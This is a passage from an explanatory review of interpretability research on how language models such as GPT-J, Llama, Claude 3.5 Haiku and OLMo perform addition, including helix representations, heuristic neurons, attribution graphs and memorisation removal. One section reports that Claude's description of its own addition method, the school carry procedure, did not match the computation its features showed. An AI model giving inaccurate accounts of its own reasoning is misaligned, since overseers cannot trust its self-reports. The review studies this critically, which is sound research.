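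The labels were only partly stable across formats. In Llama 3 8B, 594 of the 784 shared addition neurons had a label, and 53.9% had exactly the same types in all three formats. The average over the four operators was 30.6%. This is well above chance, which was about 5% for addition, and labels that were not identical often overlapped. Some of the changes could come from neurons close to the 60% threshold, because a slight difference in activation can move them across it. Still, many of these neurons do not follow one fixed rule in every format.

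### Does a rule about the result need the result first?

A neuron that fires when the result is between 150 and 180 could do so by subtracting the operands. Its input is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. If the stream represents the size of each operand along a straight line, weights of +1 and −1 give 226 − 68 = 158 in a single step. Llama's neurons multiply two such weighted sums, after passing one through an activation function, which lets a neuron respond strongly only within a certain interval. The weights would then store the interval, but the neuron would calculate the difference afresh for each question.

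A rule about the last digit is harder to apply in one step. The difference between the last digits is 6 − 8 = −2 in 226−68 and 8 − 0 = 8 in 168−10, yet both subtractions give an answer ending in 8. A neuron that worked from this difference would have to respond to −2 and 8 but to nothing in between. More plausibly, earlier layers combine the operands and the neuron responds to their output.

Later findings support this. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that MLP layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build a representation of the sum and layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it. They could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 build it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, report that Llama 3.1 8B forms an ordinary sum even when the question is about months, then converts it into a month.

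The probes and labels of Naganna and colleagues support the same conclusion for Llama 3 8B. For questions written in symbols, their probe recovered the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards, and its accuracy peaked at 92% in layer 29. Many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled are in these layers. About four in five of the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave the shared addition neurons were rules about the result rather than an operand.

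Many of the rules may therefore describe how the model turns a partly formed sum into a token, rather than how it gets the sum. The later neurons might not use the information the probe reads. Even so, a list of rules about the result doesn't fully explain addition unless it also explains how the model works out which rules apply.

### Would the labels fit another mechanism?

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that defining the heuristics by what people can recognise may have influenced their findings. They also tried many rules on each neuron. For remainders alone, eleven divisors between 2 and 15 gave 83 possible rules for each operand and 83 for the result. Trying more rules makes it easier for one of them to fit, so the significance of the 91% depends on how often the same procedure would label neurons unrelated to arithmetic.

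The procedure can also give a rule's label to a neuron that belongs to an algorithm. For example, a neuron in a Clock network might have an activation that rises and falls in a smooth wave of period 10 and peaks at results ending in 8. If 3,000 questions have results ending in 8, the neuron fires most strongly on those same 3,000, so the match is perfect and the neuron gets the label "ends in 8". The label leaves out that the neuron also fires fairly strongly for results ending in 7 and 9, which would reveal the wave.

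Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are parts of larger groups that each produce one digit of the answer. For each digit position, they examined the 20 neurons that responded most clearly to it in ten layers of Llama 3 8B. Many showed the kinds of patterns that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and the pattern usually suited the position. For example, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but if it holds up, the rules are more organised than the word "bag" implies.

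Researchers can define candidate rules before looking inside a model, instead of deriving them from its neurons. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for the task of comparing quantities that have units. It defines the possible heuristics and the correct rule from the task itself, then tests which candidate best predicts the model's answers and its responses to interventions. This reduces the risk of finding rules only because one searched for them. The paper acknowledges that its methods cannot rule out exact computation, which may coexist with heuristics in the same model.

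### Neither an algorithm nor memorisation?

There is strong evidence that the model does not memorise the answers to individual sums. A neuron that fires for 4,216 subtractions is not storing the answer to one particular subtraction, and a few thousand such neurons account for most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues still call the heuristics "memorized rules" and place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and an algorithm. On their account, the model has memorised the rules and combines them anew for each question.

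Their case against an algorithm is weaker. They emphasise that the rules are separate and have no order, but some algorithms need no order. Ten rules for the last digit and 100 for ranges of ten, such as 150 to 159, can identify every number from 0 to 999. For example, "ends in 8" and "between 150 and 159" leave only 158, whichever rule is applied first. These 110 rules would replace a table with a million entries, as long as the network could always tell which of them apply.

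McCracken and colleagues report that the small networks trained on modular addition work in much this way. Zhong and colleagues found that these networks sometimes run several copies of an algorithm in parallel.

Nikankin and colleagues also treat Llama 3 8B's mistakes as evidence against a genuine algorithm, which they argue should be robust. But a network adds up many imprecise signals, so it could follow a general procedure and still get 3% of additions wrong.

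Better evidence for a bag of heuristics is that the rules have gaps. Some neurons do not fire for every question that fits their rule, or give the correct answer little support when they do. In the small networks, the neurons' responses followed a formula that covered every sum. If Llama's neurons also follow a formula, the gaps are faults in carrying out an algorithm, but if each neuron covers its own irregular set of questions, the model relies on a patchwork of rules. The labels cannot distinguish these cases, because a neuron can be labelled with a rule even when up to 40% of its strongest responses are to questions that do not fit it.

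## February 2025: the claim that models add by rotating number representations

Four months after Nikankin and colleagues proposed the bag of heuristics, Kantamneni and Tegmark argued for a general procedure, in which language models place numbers on circles and add them by adding angles. This resembles the Clock in the small networks trained on modular addition.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia did much better than in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used larger numbers and gave the models only the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark put a short instruction before each sum, such as "Output ONLY a number", which made the models much more accurate. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, because its MLP layers have a simpler design than Llama's.

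### Fitting a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first recorded GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for 360 numbers. The vectors varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10, much as Zhou and colleagues had found in GPT-2-XL. For numbers below 100, the vectors also moved steadily in one direction as the numbers grew. This pattern broke sharply at 100. GPT-J therefore seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, and the researchers limited their account to operands of one or two digits.

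A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. The formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose combines one line with four circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The nine terms in brackets depend only on the number a. C is a table of weights that turns these terms into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size of GPT-J's residual stream. To find C, the researchers compressed the vectors recorded for the numbers 0 through 99 down to 100 dimensions, fitted the formula to them with linear regression, and converted the result back to 4,096 dimensions.

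Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. They included 100 both because it was strong in the data and because people write numbers in base 10. The period of 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers and disappeared when they analysed 361, though later tests showed that the model uses it.

### Does the model use the helix?

A good fit shows only that the vectors resemble a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the formula's output into the model. For example, they could run the model on 12+48 and replace its state at the 12 with the formula's vector for 27. If the formula keeps the information needed for the addition, the logit of 75, the sum of 27 and 48, should rise. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of sums and compared the helix with other replacements.

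| Replacement for the state at the first operand | Rise in the correct answer's logit, best layer |
|---|---|
| The full recorded state | 8.34 |
| Helix: a line and four circles | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

Nine principal components give the closest copy of the recorded vectors that nine dimensions allow, because they are the directions in which the vectors vary most. The helix is a less exact copy but restored more of the answer's logit, so it must capture more of what the model uses for addition. Leaving out the line made little difference, so the circles account for most of the restored logit.

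These figures don't measure how often the model gave the right answer. A replacement could raise the logit of 75 but also those of 65 and 85.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the helix worked only because its nine-term formula could fit almost anything. They shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the vector for 27 might be paired with 63. If flexibility explained the result, the shuffled helix should have worked too, but patching it in had no meaningful effect. In another check, they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, and it still beat the principal components. Removing the helix's directions from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

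The shuffling test shows that the order of the numbers matters, but ordered shapes other than a helix could also pass it. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared six shapes as descriptions of the same three models' states at the equals sign during two-digit addition and multiplication. Whenever the data strongly favoured one shape, it was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus, which combines two circles with different periods. They see this as a refinement of the helix account.

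The helix works less well for some other operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test on five tasks with a single changing number.

| Task | Full state | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

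Even on the last task, which only requires the model to repeat a, the helix did slightly worse than the principal components. GPT-J's number representations probably contain structure beyond the helix that the model uses for these tasks but mostly not for addition.

### Adding 27 and 48 on two circles

On the circle of period 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 27 is at 27 × 36 = 972 degrees, which is two full turns and 252 degrees. The number 48 is at 1,728 degrees, or four full turns and 288 degrees. Adding 252 and 288 gives 540, which is one full turn and 180 degrees. Five steps of 36 degrees make 180, so the last digit of the sum is 5.

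On the circle of period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 48 is at 172.8. The two angles add up to 270 degrees, which is the position of the answer, 75.

The larger circle gives the whole answer, but the smaller one separates 75 from its neighbours by ten times the angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark think models use circles to protect against small errors. To test this, they fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by their positions along it. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but this method got less than 20% of sums right for answers below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

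This method needs no separate step for carrying. In 27+48 the units add up to 15, and the angles on the larger circle already include the extra ten. But sums of 100 or more go past a full turn, so 64+63 ends up at the same place as 27. The model needs another signal to distinguish 127 from 27, which could come from the line or from a wave with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many late neurons affect the logits with a period of 200, which would separate these two answers.

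### The four steps in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. On the proposed account, they add two numbers in four steps:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at that operand's own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position.
3. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLP layers from 19 to 27, with help from a few attention heads, turn the sum's helix into logits.

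Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of all of them. Eleven of the twenty carried the operands' helices to the last position. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, took the sum's helix from earlier MLP layers and passed it on to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, carried all three helices. Only these four could have helped create the sum's helix, so the MLP layers must have been mainly responsible for creating it. Eleven MLP layers accounted for 95% of the effect of all 28.

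Kantamneni and Tegmark distinguished the third step from the fourth by measuring how much each MLP layer changed the logits directly and how much through later layers. Layers 14 to 18 acted mostly through later layers, and their outputs matched the sum's helix more and more closely. From layer 19 on, the match worsened and the direct effect on the logits grew.

The inputs to individual neurons also changed at layer 19, depending mainly on a and b before it and mainly on a+b afterwards. The researchers selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, which were enough for the model to answer 80% of the test sums when average values replaced the rest. They fitted each neuron's input with a combination of straight lines and waves in a, b and a+b, using the same four periods as the helix. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the neurons kept roughly 75% of their performance.

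### The step that nobody isolated

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find out how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities, as in the Clock, but could not isolate this calculation. They point out that the Pizza networks reach the same result by approximating an integral.

The researchers nevertheless take the sum's helix as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. This inference is too strong, because a model that represents every number as a helix will probably represent 75 as a helix however it arrives at 75. It could rotate one operand's circle by the other's angle, use the Pizza method, or apply stored rules for pairs of last digits, and in each case the researchers could find helix(75) at the last position.

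A direct test would turn an operand's circle by a chosen angle and check whether the sum's circle turns by the same angle. The patching experiments did not test this, because they replaced one whole number with another. Kumar and colleagues intervened on the directions that a shape occupies, which kept about 61% of the effect of intervening on all the directions their probe had found, but they did not move the state along the shape either.

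They also found that a shape often belongs to a related quantity. For example, the last digit of 27+48 depends on the 7 and the 8, so a circle that seems to represent that digit could come from the directions that represent the operands. When they removed the directions of related quantities, the evidence for the shape grew stronger in only 19% of the cases they judged. They counted the other 81% as inherited. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the rest, so the model may well use them. But finding a circle for a quantity doesn't show that the model built one specifically for it.

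Llama 3.1 8B is the best of the three models at addition but fits the account least closely. Its operands form good helices, but the sum's helix describes its state at the last position much less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's MLP layers, which multiply two signals together, make other methods possible. In a blog post about the paper, Kantamneni writes that language models probably use several algorithms coupled together. Feucht and colleagues later identified neurons in Llama that form the sum on several circles.

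Periodic features matter less in at least one newer model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of directions that control the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. The 11 directions closest to the Fourier features in each set recovered about 84% of the whole set's effect in Llama, but about 23% in Gemma. Gemma's other 11 directions recovered about 7%, and the full effect appeared only when the researchers used both groups together.

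Juan and colleagues also tried to set the answer by changing the Fourier features directly. The intended number became Llama's top prediction in 52% of cases, but Gemma's in only about 5%, which is close to chance. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, and Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected such models to need additional algorithms. But tokenisation can't explain every exception. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that the number embeddings of the open model OLMo 2 32B depart from the usual wave pattern.

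### Rules and waves in the same neurons

The evidence for the Clock overlaps with the evidence for the bag of heuristics more than *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggests by placing the two in opposing camps. Both teams studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and closely related versions of Llama. Both found that 1% to 2% of the neurons they examined account for most of the computation, and that the answer forms in the middle and late MLP layers. They were largely describing the same kind of neuron, Kantamneni and Tegmark in terms of the waves it reads and writes, and Nikankin and colleagues in terms of the sums on which it fires.

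A rule for results ending in one digit, such as 8, can be the top of a wave of period 10, and a rule for a range of results can be the top of a slower wave. For example, a wave of period 100 that peaks at 75 stays above 0.8 from 65 to 85, so it looks like a rule for results in that range.

Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are involved, but only as part of the mechanism, and write that many heuristics rely on them. On this view, the helix represents the numbers that the heuristics take as input. The two teams still disagree about whether the neurons jointly carry out one formula or make separate contributions that happen to be enough for most sums.

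### Predictions that could separate the accounts

Several of the findings fit both accounts. Neither mechanism stores whole sums, so both can answer sums absent from training. In both, a small group of neurons can largely determine the answer, and removing the neurons that respond most strongly to a sum should make the model worse at answering it.

The errors also fit both explanations. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If missed carries caused the low answers, these errors should occur mainly when the units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others, which is evidence against school addition with dropped carries. But a model can get the last digit right and the size wrong either by misreading a helix or by combining good rules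 for digits with weaker rules for size.

To separate the accounts, researchers would have to look beyond each neuron's strongest responses.

| Test | If the neurons follow one rotation formula | If they follow separate rules |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron that prefers results ending in 5 receives one ending in 4 or 6 | It responds fairly strongly | It may respond no more than to any other wrong digit |
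| Researchers fit a neuron on some sums and predict its response to others | The formula predicts the other responses | Irregular gaps appear that the fit does not predict |
| Researchers place an operand halfway between 27 and 28 and add 48 | 75 and 76 receive about equal support | There is no general reason for an even split |
| Researchers compare the angles that neurons read with the angles they write | The output angle is the sum of the two operands' angles | The angles need not be related |

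Comparing the angles would be especially informative because it concerns how neurons combine the operands. In the Pizza networks that Yip and colleagues studied, each neuron read both operands at the same angle and wrote at twice that angle. A similar relation across many neurons in GPT-J would be hard to explain as a collection of unrelated rules. But it would not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Researchers could do that with the test by Zhong and colleagues, which checks whether support for the right answer depends on the difference between the operands.

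Testing a wider range of numbers would also help. Nikankin and colleagues' neuron for results between 150 and 180 cannot follow a pure wave of period 100, because that wave would also peak near 65 and 265. It could still follow a combination of several waves and a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark used operands below 100, so sums reach only 198 and a wave of period 100 completes fewer than two cycles. Their formula also does not cover larger operands, because GPT-J's number representations change abruptly at 100.

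Both accounts could also be partly right about the same model. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models generally produce outputs through parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which may duplicate or compensate for one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one method among several. The 75% of performance that their waves recovered could come from some neurons following the formula closely while others follow narrower rules, or from all of them following it imprecisely. The average does not distinguish these possibilities, but each neuron's fit error could.

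## 2025: table-like features in Claude, and arithmetic lost with the weights that store memorised text

In March 2025, a month after Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the helix, researchers at Anthropic described how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, and called a key step a lookup table. That October, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed the weights that an open model used to recite memorised text, and the model's arithmetic got much worse. Both findings could be explained without memorised sums. A table of digit pairs is far smaller than a table of sums, and a model may use some weights rarely without storing particular sums in them.

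### Features and attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, needed units that are easier to interpret than neurons, because a single neuron often does several unrelated jobs. They trained a substitute for Claude's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. A feature works like an MLP neuron, except that it can write to several later layers. They trained the substitute to reproduce the outputs of the real MLP layers with as few active features as possible.

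For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logit of the answer. They drop the weak contributions, manually group features with similar roles, and call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. The graph describes how the substitute model reaches the answer, so it is only a hypothesis about how Claude does. To test it, they suppress or swap features in Claude itself and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

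Researchers usually have to guess what a feature means from the text that activates it, but for two-digit addition Lindsey and colleagues could check every case. They gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign, with one operand on each axis. A feature that depends on only one operand produces stripes. A feature for sums near 92 produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum, such as 40+52 and 50+42, lie on the same diagonal. A feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 produces a grid of points ten apart in each direction.

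The team used these plots to correct some of its labels. It had mistaken a 6-and-9 feature for one that fires whenever a sum ends in 5, because it had looked only at passages of text. A feature that fires for every sum ending in 5 would represent a result, whereas the 6-and-9 feature represents a single entry in a table of digit pairs.

### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36+59, one path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

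Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 95 is the one closest to 92. If the last digit is right, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. As with the helix, carrying needs no separate step, because the estimate already includes the ten from 6+9.

The Anthropic team tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. When they suppressed those for the 9 in 59, it answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6+6 would have given, so the exact wrong digit may not be informative. Suppressing the features for the rough size of an operand disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. Claude therefore seems to compute the rough size and the last digit largely independently.

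The table step has a mathematical explanation. A feature adds up its inputs and fires if the total is above zero. If the inputs describe the two operands separately, the total for a+b has the form g(a) + h(b), where g and h can be any functions. For any choice of g and h,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

Suppose a feature should fire only when the sum is 5. The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 must then both be positive, so the left side is positive. At least one total on the right must also be positive, so the feature wrongly fires for 1+3 or 2+4. No feature of this kind can therefore recognise a sum of 5 directly from the operands. But a feature can recognise a single pair of digits, and a later feature can combine all the pairs with the same result. The Anthropic team found this arrangement in the weights between features. For example, features that favour answers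 ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 and 9 and from features for 7 and 8.

The same difficulty arose with the rules about last digits in Llama 3 8B, which seemed to need some processing in earlier layers. In Claude, the digit-pair features would provide that processing. Other networks can overcome the constraint without digit pairs, as the Pizza networks do by combining many neurons that each respond to a range of angles.

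*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, rejects two simpler explanations, a massive memorised table of sums and the longhand method taught in school. The table Lindsey and colleagues describe has entries for pairs of digits, and 100 pairs are enough to find the last digit of any sum. Like the rules Nikankin and colleagues found, the features give partial information about the answer. But some features build on others, so the Anthropic team calls them a "graph of heuristics" instead of a bag of heuristics.

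The team also compared its findings with the helix account and regards the features as rough and precise versions of the same method. But some important features do not fit that account, such as one for sums that start with 9, which has no simple description in terms of waves.

### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active in many texts that contain no written sum, which suggests that it isn't just part of a response to familiar exercises like 36+59.

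One was a table of astronomical measurements. Each measurement period had lasted 38 to 39 minutes and the latest had started at minute 6, so Claude predicted that it would end at minute 45. In another, a column of costs rose by about $8,970 a month, and $26,880 was followed by $35,820. Adding exactly $8,970 would have given $35,850, but 26 thousand plus roughly 9 thousand gives 35 thousand either way, which is probably why the feature fired.

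The third case was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and the volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The graph for this prediction contained five features the researchers recognised from ordinary sums. It also contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

Claude might have seen volume 36 of *Polymer* paired with 1995 many times, so it could have recalled the year. To check, the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9+9=18. A strong signal for a final 8 might have overridden a recalled year, but suppressing the 6-and-9 feature without replacing it also changed the prediction, so Claude relied on the feature here.

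These cases are evidence against recall of whole sums. Claude's training text may well contain "36+59=95", but a table of start and end times does not include "6+39=45". The model has to work out that it needs to add and which numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues do not know how it does this.

They also looked at a two-step calculation, in which Claude completed a line of code containing (4+5)\*3 with 27. The features for 4+5 pushed the model towards answering 9. Because other features indicated that a multiplication was still to come, the 4+5 features also activated features that used the 9 as an intermediate result. By the working definitions, using an intermediate result in a later step is a mark of a procedure. Here that result came from features that look like entries in a table, so lookup and procedure can be parts of the same calculation.

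### Claude's description of its own method

After Claude answered 95 to 36+59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers made an attribution graph for the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as for the sum alone, including those for a rough estimate that Claude had not mentioned.

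The researchers think Claude learned to explain addition and to do it in different ways. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which usually describe the school method. Training taught it to add by adjusting its weights until its answers were right, which did not require its method to match those explanations.

The reply was partly right, since Claude does seem to combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but it didn't match how Claude got the tens digit. The graph doesn't rule out that Claude represents a carry, because it captures only part of what the model does. Still, the exchange is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as evidence of how its layers produced an answer. The school method might have been an accurate description if Claude had written out the steps first and used them to get the answer, but here it wrote them afterwards.

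### Could the transcoder have created the table?

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and warn that the cases are a biased sample. The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so the graphs can't show why attention brought particular information to the equals sign. The transcoder has an average normalised error of 21.7%.

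A more basic problem is that a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrated this with a layer that turns numbers into their absolute values, so that −3 becomes 3. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input appear 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a feature that fired for this input and produced the matching output, as if the layer had memorised it, although the layer had not. The extra feature let the transcoder handle the common input with one active feature instead of three.

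*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a related failure in the kind of transcoder that Anthropic used for Claude. The researchers built a small network that computed a true-or-false formula in two steps. The cross-layer transcoder gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs, but it skipped the intermediate step. Its features acted as a lookup table, although the network itself did not use one. A transcoder that handled each layer separately recovered both steps.

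The digit-pair features in Claude could be a similar artefact. Suppose Claude found the last digit by rotating a circle of period 10. A transcoder that has to keep few features active might use a separate feature for each pair of digits, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, although Claude stored no such pairs. Swapping the 6-and-9 feature for the 9-and-9 feature would still change 1995 to 1998, because the features lead to those last digits however Claude normally finds them.

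The swap is therefore strong evidence that Claude handles the last digit separately and in the same way across contexts, but weaker evidence that it keeps the digit pairs in a table. Researchers could check whether the model's own neurons for 6 and 9 also respond fairly strongly to neighbouring pairs such as 6 and 8, as they would if Claude used a rotation.

### Ranking weights by how much typical text depends on them

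In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire started with memorisation rather than arithmetic. They looked for the weights that support memorised text, then removed them and measured which abilities declined. They worked mainly with OLMo 2 7B, whose training text is public.

Their method measures how the loss, or prediction error, responds to small changes in many weights at once. They call each pattern of changes a direction. The curvature in a direction is high if a small change in that direction makes the loss rise steeply, and low if the loss barely changes.

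For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because slight changes to the weights can destroy exact recall. But each passage depends on different directions, so the curvature in these directions is low when averaged over many texts. Suppose a change in direction A raises the loss by 0.1 on each of 1,000 texts, while a change in direction B raises it by 10 on one text and has no effect on the others. The average rise is 0.1 for A and 0.01 for B, so B ranks lower even though its effect on that one text is 100 times as large.

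A model has far too many weights for researchers to measure the curvature in every direction exactly, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It has four steps:

1. They run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix, they record the vectors that enter it and how sensitive the loss is to changes in the vectors that leave it.
2. They find the main directions among the incoming vectors and among the sensitivities. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction defines one component of the matrix.
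3. They score each component by multiplying the strength of its input direction by the sensitivity of the loss to its output direction.
4. They keep the highest-scoring components until these account for 60% of the total score, and set the rest to zero.

They made this edit in two of the three weight matrices in each of the MLP layers 23, 24 and 25. They chose these layers by testing different layers and thresholds, partly on passages the model had memorised, but the ranking itself needed no labels for which texts were memorised.

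As a check, the researchers made a similar edit to image classifiers, which they had forced to memorise by giving 10% of the training images random labels. After the edit, the share of these images that the classifier gave their random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share it gave their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The removed components had therefore stored memorised labels and were not needed for the general task.

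### What OLMo lost

Given the first 64 tokens of each passage in a set of memorised training passages, OLMo produced the next 48 exactly for 99.9% of them before the edit and 3.4% after it. On famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, exact recall fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities declined much less.

| Task | Performance after the edit, relative to the original model |
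|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but general damage cannot explain why arithmetic got so much worse than reasoning did. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, it fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original score and below the range in the table. Accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

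Differences in question format could distort this comparison. A guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question but almost never on a word problem that needs an exact number. One result largely avoids this problem because it compares two subjects within the same multiple-choice exam. The mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

One GSM8K problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then correctly added 20+80+160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same reasoning word for word, including both multiplications, but gave the total as 220. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work,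 attributes most of the decline on mathematics benchmarks to errors like this, in which the model keeps the right plan but gets a calculation wrong.

### Stored problems or rarely used machinery

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic but cannot tell which is right. The model may have memorised the arithmetic problems, or it may need narrowly used directions in its weights to calculate precisely. They add that the low-ranking directions could contain the kind of sophisticated structure that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, as well as memorised text or narrow rules like those of Nikankin and colleagues.

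We can't tell from the ranking which of the two explanations is right, because it measures how much the average text depends on a component, not what the component does. Suppose a model had a perfect general procedure for addition but needed it for only one token in a thousand. Damaging the procedure would make every sum wrong but barely change the average loss, so its components would rank low, next to those that store memorised passages. Logical reasoning would survive the edit if it relied on components that the model also uses for a lot of ordinary text.

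Merullo and colleagues found that, in the edited layers, two-digit additions and subtractions and memorised passages both activated the low-ranking components more strongly, relative to the high-ranking ones, than ordinary text did. But we would also expect this similarity if both depend on specialised components, whether or not the model has memorised the sums.

The choice of layers may also have contributed. The researchers edited layers 23 to 25 of 32 because editing them suppressed recitation well. In Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, the neurons that favour particular answers lie in the second half of the network. If OLMo works similarly, the edit could have damaged the step that turns a sum into a token while leaving the sum largely intact.

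Arithmetic also survived much better than recitation did. If OLMo stored sums as it stores passages, we might expect it to lose nearly all of them. But the edited model also did about as well as before on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, while its accuracy on the least common, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. Common sums might have survived for the same reason, so the partial survival of arithmetic does not rule out storage.

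Merullo and colleagues also tested BalancedSubnet, another method for removing memorised text, which searches for individual weights whose removal disrupts a chosen set of passages. It reduced exact recall of the training passages to 6.0% but left accuracy at 61.0% on GSM8K and 27.2% on multi-step arithmetic. A model can therefore lose most of a set of memorised passages and keep most of its arithmetic, which weakens the case that the two depend on the same weights. But the model might still have kept stored sums, because BalancedSubnet targets particular passages and the model could still recite 60.0% of the historical quotations.

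### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more by adding many sums, chosen at random from a given range, to the text on which they measure curvature. They could then rank the components again, make the edit, and test the model on the sums they left out.

If all sums depended on shared components, adding some sums to the text would make those components matter for much more of it, and they would move up the ranking. The edit would then spare them, and the model would still answer the sums that the researchers had left out. If each sum had its own components, adding some sums would not protect the others. The researchers would have to remove the same number of components in each edit, so that any improvement did not come from removing fewer.

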